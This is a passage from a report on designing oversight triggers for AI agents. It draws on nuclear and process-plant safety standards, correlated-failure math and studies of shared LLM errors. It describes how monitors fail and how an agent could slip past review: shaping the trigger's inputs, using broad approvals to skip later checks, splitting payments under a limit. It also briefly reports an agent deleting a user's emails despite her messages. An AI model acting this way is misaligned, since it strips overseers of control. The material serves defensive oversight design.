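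*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) shows why it helps to report both kinds of error. It used 23,000 benchmark cases to test an AI system that checks credit applications. Adding a second model to judge the evidence and try to recover missing information cut false alarms from 22.5% to 5.0%. Missed flags also fell, from 15.3% to 3.5%, so the drop in false alarms didn't come simply from flagging less. In some cases, the system should have escalated because a data provider had failed to respond and it lacked evidence it needed. The share of these cases it decided anyway fell from 55.1% to 6.5%.

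Even a direct measure of misses can change for several reasons. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell in the first half of 2026 because language models closed gaps in enforcement, while violent content became more common because of world events. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an earlier rise in nudity on Instagram to a change in how Meta trained the reviewers who label the samples, so nudity may not have actually become more common.

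Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same kinds of violations as the systems that remove content, measured prevalence could fall while users see just as much prohibited material. To detect this, a company can keep a set of old cases that people have judged carefully and mix some into each new sample.

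## Triggers the model does not control

An audit can find harmful actions that a model never flagged, but often only after the harm. To stop such an action, something other than the model has to start the review before the action takes effect. Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have had protective equipment of this kind for decades, and their engineering standards detail what keeps it independent.

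### Four conditions

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. Fraudsters often send fake notices that a supplier has changed banks, so the company wants a person to check any payment to an account it hasn't paid before. The trigger for this check is independent of the agent if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent doesn't choose the trigger's inputs. The trigger reads the account number from the payment order, and ignores any field where the agent can write "existing supplier".
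2. The agent doesn't apply the rule. Ordinary software compares the number with the accounts the company has paid before.
3. The agent can't disable the trigger. It has no permission to edit the rule or the list of known accounts.
4. The trigger doesn't share the agent's faults. A forged email might fool both the agent and a second model that reads it, but it has no effect on a comparison of account numbers.

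The agent still decides which payment to make, but it can't make the same payment look different to the trigger.

A monitor that the agent can't influence may still make the same mistakes as the agent. For example, a copy of the agent's own model on a locked server would be out of the agent's reach, but it would tend to approve the agent's mistakes.

### How plants separate protection from control

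A chemical plant's control system runs the process from minute to minute. If the level gauge sticks at 60% while the system is filling a tank, it keeps pumping. A separate protective system closes the valve when its own sensor shows that the tank is nearly full. It doesn't need a request from the control system, which has no sign that anything is wrong.

The main standard for such systems in the process industry is IEC 61511, first published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003). Its counterpart for nuclear plants is IEEE 603, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) explains how the agency's staff apply it. Both documents address all four conditions.

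| Condition | Process industry (IEC) | Nuclear plants (NRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Wrong information from the control system must not compromise safety | The safety system should measure the danger directly where practical |
| Rule | A failed communication link must not stop the protective system from making the plant safe | A software fault in an ordinary system must not affect the safety system's functions |
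| Disabling | Keys or passwords protect bypass switches, and an alarm or procedure alerts the operator to a bypass | Only qualified staff can reach the bypass controls, with the control room's permission |
| Shared faults | Failure calculations must include common-cause failures | Designers must consider whether one software error could defeat several backups |

Direct measurement matters for AI agents too. In the NRC's example, a reactor needs protection against loss of coolant flow. A flow sensor measures the flow directly. Pump speed is an indirect measure, so a designer who uses it has to show that it remains valid in every relevant event. An agent's statement that its tests passed is also indirect evidence, while the test server's record is closer to a direct measurement. Air France 447 shows the danger of a shared input, since the autopilot and the stall warning both depended on speed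 measurements.

The NRC also expects a protective action to run to completion once it starts, and expects operators to be able to start one by hand even if the computer fails. Summer Yue had no such manual control when OpenClaw began deleting emails. Yue's messages from the phone went to the agent, so they worked only if the agent obeyed them. A switch that cut the agent's access to the mailbox would have stopped the deletions even if the agent ignored the messages.

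Engineers also have to choose what happens when the protective system breaks. Under the NRC's guidance, a failure in the system that shuts down a reactor should typically trigger a shutdown, but a failure in many other safety functions should leave equipment as it is. AI systems need the same case-by-case choice. If the check crashes, an AI can hold a supplier's payment until the check works again, but a self-driving car in the middle of an intersection often can't safely stop and wait.

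Separating protective systems from control systems has drawbacks, and plants vary in how far they do it. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), by the 61508 Association, an industry group, describes a range of arrangements. At one end, the two systems have no connection and often come from different suppliers. In the middle, they have separate controllers on a shared network. At the other end, both run in the same controller. The Association found that the shared network was becoming more common in 2017 and the shared controller was still rare.

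Sharing equipment can be convenient, but it makes independence harder to demonstrate. For example, the same team may design and maintain both systems and make the same mistake in each. A permission check inside an agent's own program resembles the shared controller, because the company has to show that nothing the agent runs could alter the check. Putting the check on a separate server with its own passwords leaves the company less to prove but adds another system to maintain.

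These methods transfer best when an instrument can measure the danger. A sensor can detect that a tank is nearly full, but not that a user would object to a deletion. Judging that requires a person or a model, and safety engineers have been wary of models. The IEC's 2003 text excludes artificial intelligence from one class of protective controllers, the general-purpose ones that a plant adopts based on past use, for functions at the second of four safety levels. The standard has a later edition, which iTeh Standards' *IEC 61511-1:2016* lists with a 2017 amendment.

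### The beta-factor model

Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss only 1% if their failures are unrelated (10% × 10%). Safety engineers rarely assume this. They commonly use the beta-factor model, in which a share *β* of each check's failures comes from a cause that disables all the checks at once. If each check misses a share *p* of cases, then approximately:

share that both miss = *β* × *p* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)²

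The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers cases in which both checks fail for separate reasons. If *p* is 10% and *β* is 30%, the result is 3% + (7%)², or about 3.5%, which is three and a half times the 1% expected if the failures were unrelated.

| Share of failures in common (*β*) | Missed by two checks | Missed by three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
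| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

When 30% of failures are shared, adding a third check of the same quality lowers the total failure rate only from 3.5% to 3.0%. Making the two existing checks different enough that they share only 10% of their failures lowers it to 1.8%. A company that can fund only one improvement should usually choose a different kind of check over another of the same kind.

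The model simplifies by assuming that all the checks are equally good and that a shared cause always defeats every one of them. It also came from work on equipment, and the NRC notes that software fails because of design errors, not at random as worn parts do. Two copies of an ordinary program will make the same error on the same input, which puts *β* close to 100%.

Using different designs also has limits. Two checks from different companies may both misread the same ambiguous spending policy, and two designs are more complex to maintain than one. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes adopting a newer edition of IEEE 603 that includes a clause on common-cause failure. Under that clause, designers would have to address any such failure that could defeat a safety function, but they could justify measures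 other than different designs.

A company can estimate how much its own checks' failures overlap by planting harmful cases and passing all of them through both checks. Suppose each check misses 20 of 200 planted cases. If the failures were unrelated, about two cases would get past both. If seven do, the joint miss rate is 3.5%, which corresponds to a *β* of 30%. This estimate is rough because it relies on so few cases. The second check missed seven of the 20 cases that got past the first, but the true share it would miss could plausibly be between 15% and 59%.

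### Errors that language models share

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from tests that give many models the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On a four-option question, models picking a wrong option at random would match a third of the time.

Majority voting is a weak safeguard because it discards correct minority answers. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, then, some model had the right answer. A trigger could instead send every disagreement to a person. With 15 models, that might mean escalating a large share of all questions, so a company would have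 to find out how many models it could use without overloading its reviewers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. This is a reason for caution about Codex and Claude Code, where the checker and the agent come from the same company. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, which could offset some of the benefit of better checkers. In the beta-factor model, two checks that each miss 10% and share 30% of their failures jointly miss 3.5%. If each check misses only 5% but they share 60% of their failures, they still jointly miss 3.0%.

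Forecasting gives a more dramatic figure, but one that is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means that errors rise and fall together perfectly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 70% chance would have identical errors whether or not it happened. The gap between models and people is still informative, although it may partly reflect more random noise in each person's forecasts.

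Another test found much less shared structure. Ali (2026) looked across 24 models for groups of questions that tended to be right or wrong together, as gaps in particular areas of knowledge would produce (*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*). Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on one small model. The remaining marginal pattern was linked to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

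Ali's result is compatible with the legal one, because a correlation between questions doesn't reveal when nearly every model gets a particular question wrong. But it shows that models can agree for trivial reasons, such as a tendency to choose option A.

None of these tests measured how often a checker approves the harmful action an agent has just proposed. The checker has a different task from the agent, which may reduce the overlap between their failures, but it may also read the same misleading document, which would increase it. The figures are good reason not to assume that the failures are unrelated, but they don't give a value of *β* for a particular product.

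### Five triggers compared

No common trigger meets all four conditions without qualification.

| Trigger | Agent doesn't choose the inputs | Agent doesn't apply the rule | Agent can't disable it | Doesn't share the agent's faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on actions | Yes, if software records the action | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't edit the rule | Mostly, since its gaps come from its writers |
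| Separate classifier | Partly, since it may read the agent's words | Yes | Yes, if software sends it the actions | Doubtful, especially within one family of models |
| Monitor of observed events | Mostly, but the agent affects which events occur | Yes | Yes, if the monitor can pause the agent itself | Mostly, if it uses simple patterns |
| Random draw | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the draw runs elsewhere | Yes, though the reviewer may share them |
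| Person free to inspect | Only with access to the original records | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't restrict access | Mostly, unless the person relies on the agent's account |

To compare their costs, suppose that the company's agent takes 10,000 actions a month and that a person needs two minutes to review one.

Fixed rules are the easiest triggers to make independent of the model, but they use a lot of labor. Amazon Web Services recommends them in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Its baseline lets an agent read data freely but requires one person's approval for low-risk changes and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A language model may suggest how risky an action is, but ordinary software makes the final decision. If 300 of the agent's actions match a rule each month, reviewing them takes ten hours, and each action waits until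 somebody answers.

A fixed rule misses any harm its writers didn't foresee, including harm from a combination of steps that are each permitted. If payments above $5,000 need approval, the agent might pay an $8,000 invoice in two installments simply because the supplier's website suggests it. A limit on the daily total for each supplier would catch this, but every such fix adds another rule to maintain.

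People also weaken rules by granting standing approvals. AWS advises limiting each one to a specific command or resource and never approving a whole type of operation without limits. For the riskiest actions, it advises either barring standing approval or asking for confirmation again at intervals.

A separate classifier can judge actions that no rule lists, and it needs much less of people's time. If it blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as Anthropic's did, reviewing every block takes a person about 80 minutes a month. The classifier also uses computing power and briefly delays each action it checks. Its misses are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule, because nobody can read in advance what it will allow. AWS warns against relying on a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, since hostile text in that content could cause it to rate the request as low-risk.

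Monitors respond to what has happened. AWS suggests combining the type of action with signals such as the frequency and origin of requests, the time of day, and recent anomalies. The monitor in ImpasseBench looked for signs that an agent was stuck, but the agent still decided whether to ask for help.

An agent can always do some harm before a monitor stops it. Suppose the agent starts emailing 500 customers the wrong price, and a monitor pauses any agent that sends 20 emails in a minute. The monitor protects 480 customers, but 20 still get the wrong price. The same monitor wouldn't stop a single disastrous email. It also needs somebody on call to answer its alarms, and a paused agent gets nothing done until that person responds.

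A random draw can select any action, but it is a poor way to stop a single harmful one. If software holds a random 1% of actions for review, a one-off mistake has a 99% chance of getting through. A mistake that the agent makes 100 times has a 63% chance of being selected at least once, and one that it makes 300 times has a 95% chance. Reviewing 100 actions a month takes a little over three hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless actions. The draw delays only the actions it selects. A company can avoid that delay by reviewing them afterward, but then it can stop only later repetitions of a mistake.

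A person who can inspect anything at any time is the most flexible trigger. An accountant might open a payment because the supplier's name seems odd, even though no rule mentions odd names. Ten minutes of browsing each working day adds up to about three and a half hours a month, enough to check roughly 100 actions at two minutes each. The accountant will miss most of what happens in the other 9,900, and is likely to check less as the agent's track record grows. Browsing is most useful when the accountant can open the bank's records directly instead of relying on the agent's daily summary.

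### What a separate checker should see

AWS recommends that reviewers receive the agent's chain of reasoning along with the proposed action, the data behind it and the likely consequences. It says review becomes a formality without that context. Anthropic, however, found that its classifier got worse at detecting overeager actions when it could read the agent's comments.

Both can be right because starting a review and judging a case need different information. A trigger only has to flag cases that deserve attention, and the action and the user's request are usually enough for that. If it has too little information, it escalates needlessly. A reviewer has to decide whether the action should go ahead, and may need to know what the agent was trying to achieve.

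Suppose the agent wants to delete 4,000 files and explains that they are duplicates because last night's backup succeeded. A trigger that ignores the explanation will escalate the deletion to a reviewer. If the reviewer can't see the explanation, they may refuse a reasonable deletion. But if they accept it without checking and the backup failed, they may approve deleting the only copies.

The reviewer should therefore treat the explanation as a list of claims to check. They can read the backup system's log to see whether the backup succeeded, and look again at a few files to see whether they are duplicates. Checking takes longer than reading the explanation, perhaps five minutes instead of two, so it makes sense mainly for actions that are hard to undo.

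The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence may also matter. In the PRAIM study, radiologists judged each scan before the safety net could alert them that the AI disagreed. A reviewer could form a view from the action and the records before opening the agent's explanation. It is uncertain how much this would help with software agents, because their actions may make little sense without the explanation.

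An agent's explanation needs independent confirmation only when it offers reassurance. If the agent writes that it isn't sure the backup finished, that alone justifies a review, even if nobody has checked the claim.

### Why the model's own requests are still useful

The strongest argument for letting a model ask for oversight is that outside rules cannot use information that only the model has noticed. Suppose the payment agent processes a $900 invoice for repairs to an office roof. The supplier and bank account are familiar, and the amount is ordinary. But the week before, while looking for an address, the agent read a letter showing that the company sold that building in March. No other part of the system has read both documents. No fixed rule covers this case, and a classifier that sees only the payment and the user's instructions cannot detect the problem.

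The company could give the classifier everything that the agent reads, but that would cost about as much as running the agent twice. The classifier would also see the same misleading documents, and it still might not connect the letter to the invoice. If the agent asks a question instead, answering it takes somebody two minutes.

When other triggers are also in place, the value of the agent's requests depends on how many harmful actions only those requests catch. In this invented example, 100 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, and reviewers judge every case correctly.

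| Triggers in use | Reviews a month | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's requests only | 200 | 60 |
| Independent triggers only | 400 | 70 |
| Both | 520 | 76 |

The agent's requests catch 60 harmful actions, but the independent triggers would have sent 54 of those to a reviewer anyway. Adding the requests to the independent triggers stops six more harmful actions and takes four more hours of review, which is probably worthwhile. Relying on the requests alone would let through 16 more harmful actions than using both.

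### Requests that can add review but never remove it

A layered design for the payment agent could work as follows:

1. Software refuses a few actions outright, such as changing the approval rules.
2. Fixed rules send listed actions to a person, including any payment to a new account.
3. A classifier examines the remaining actions that could affect anything outside the agent's workspace, and sends doubtful ones to a person.
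4. Software draws a small random sample from whatever is left.
5. A monitor watches the results and can pause the agent.
6. The agent can request a review of anything at any point, and a person can inspect the records or stop the agent at any point.

For the steps that come before an action runs, the rule is:

escalate if a fixed rule matches, or the classifier objects, or the draw selects the action, or the agent asks

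An agent that stays silent does not affect the other three conditions. The design fails if somebody later changes the rule to "escalate if the classifier objects and the agent is less than 95% sure". This would avoid some needless reviews, but an overconfident agent could then override the classifier's objection.

A request can also let the agent avoid later review. If the accountant lets the agent tidy the supplier list, and the software treats this as approval for whatever follows, the agent can delete 40 suppliers without triggering the rule on deletions. Each approval should normally cover only one action, as in Claude Code. The agent also should not be able to withdraw a request once a reviewer has it, for the same reason that a reactor's protective action, once started, runs to completion.

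An agent that asks for review too often can use up the time reviewers need for cases from the other triggers. If reviewers can handle 450 cases a month and the agent's requests rise from 200 to 500, the 400 cases from the independent triggers have to compete with them. The company could keep the agent's requests in a separate queue and have reviewers handle the independent triggers first. Some of the agent's urgent questions would then wait longer, so a person might still need to skim its queue for them.

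Every layer also needs a plan for when no reviewer responds. AWS recommends setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager, or the system takes a safe default action, typically blocking the operation. Blocking a payment may incur a late fee, but that is usually acceptable.

The 520 reviews in the example take more than 17 hours a month. A small company that doesn't have that much time can save most of it by narrowing the fixed rules, for example by exempting small payments to long-standing suppliers. It should still review a random sample of the exempt payments, because otherwise it is unlikely to learn if the exemption was a mistake.

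### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems, but it leaves open what should start a review. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces with amendments up to July 27, 2026, requires designs that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

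- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 doesn't prohibit self-triggered escalation. But a person probably can't monitor a system for anomalies if they see only the cases it escalates. The duty to monitor therefore seems to require at least some access to the other cases, through records, samples or separate alarms. The words "appropriate and proportionate" leave companies room to argue about how much access is enough.

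The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a camera. Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately verify it, however confident the system is. Verifying separately reduces shared errors, because a second person who already knows the first one's answer may just repeat it. The rule covers only the matches that the system reports, so nobody reviews a face that it failed to recognize. There is also an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate.

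None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | From December 2, 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |
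| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030, even without such a change |

The regulation also moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write matching rules under the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028.

Software that reads mammograms would generally fall under the date for medical devices. A private clinic that buys such a system before August 2028 could keep using it for years without Article 14 applying, as long as the maker doesn't significantly change its design.
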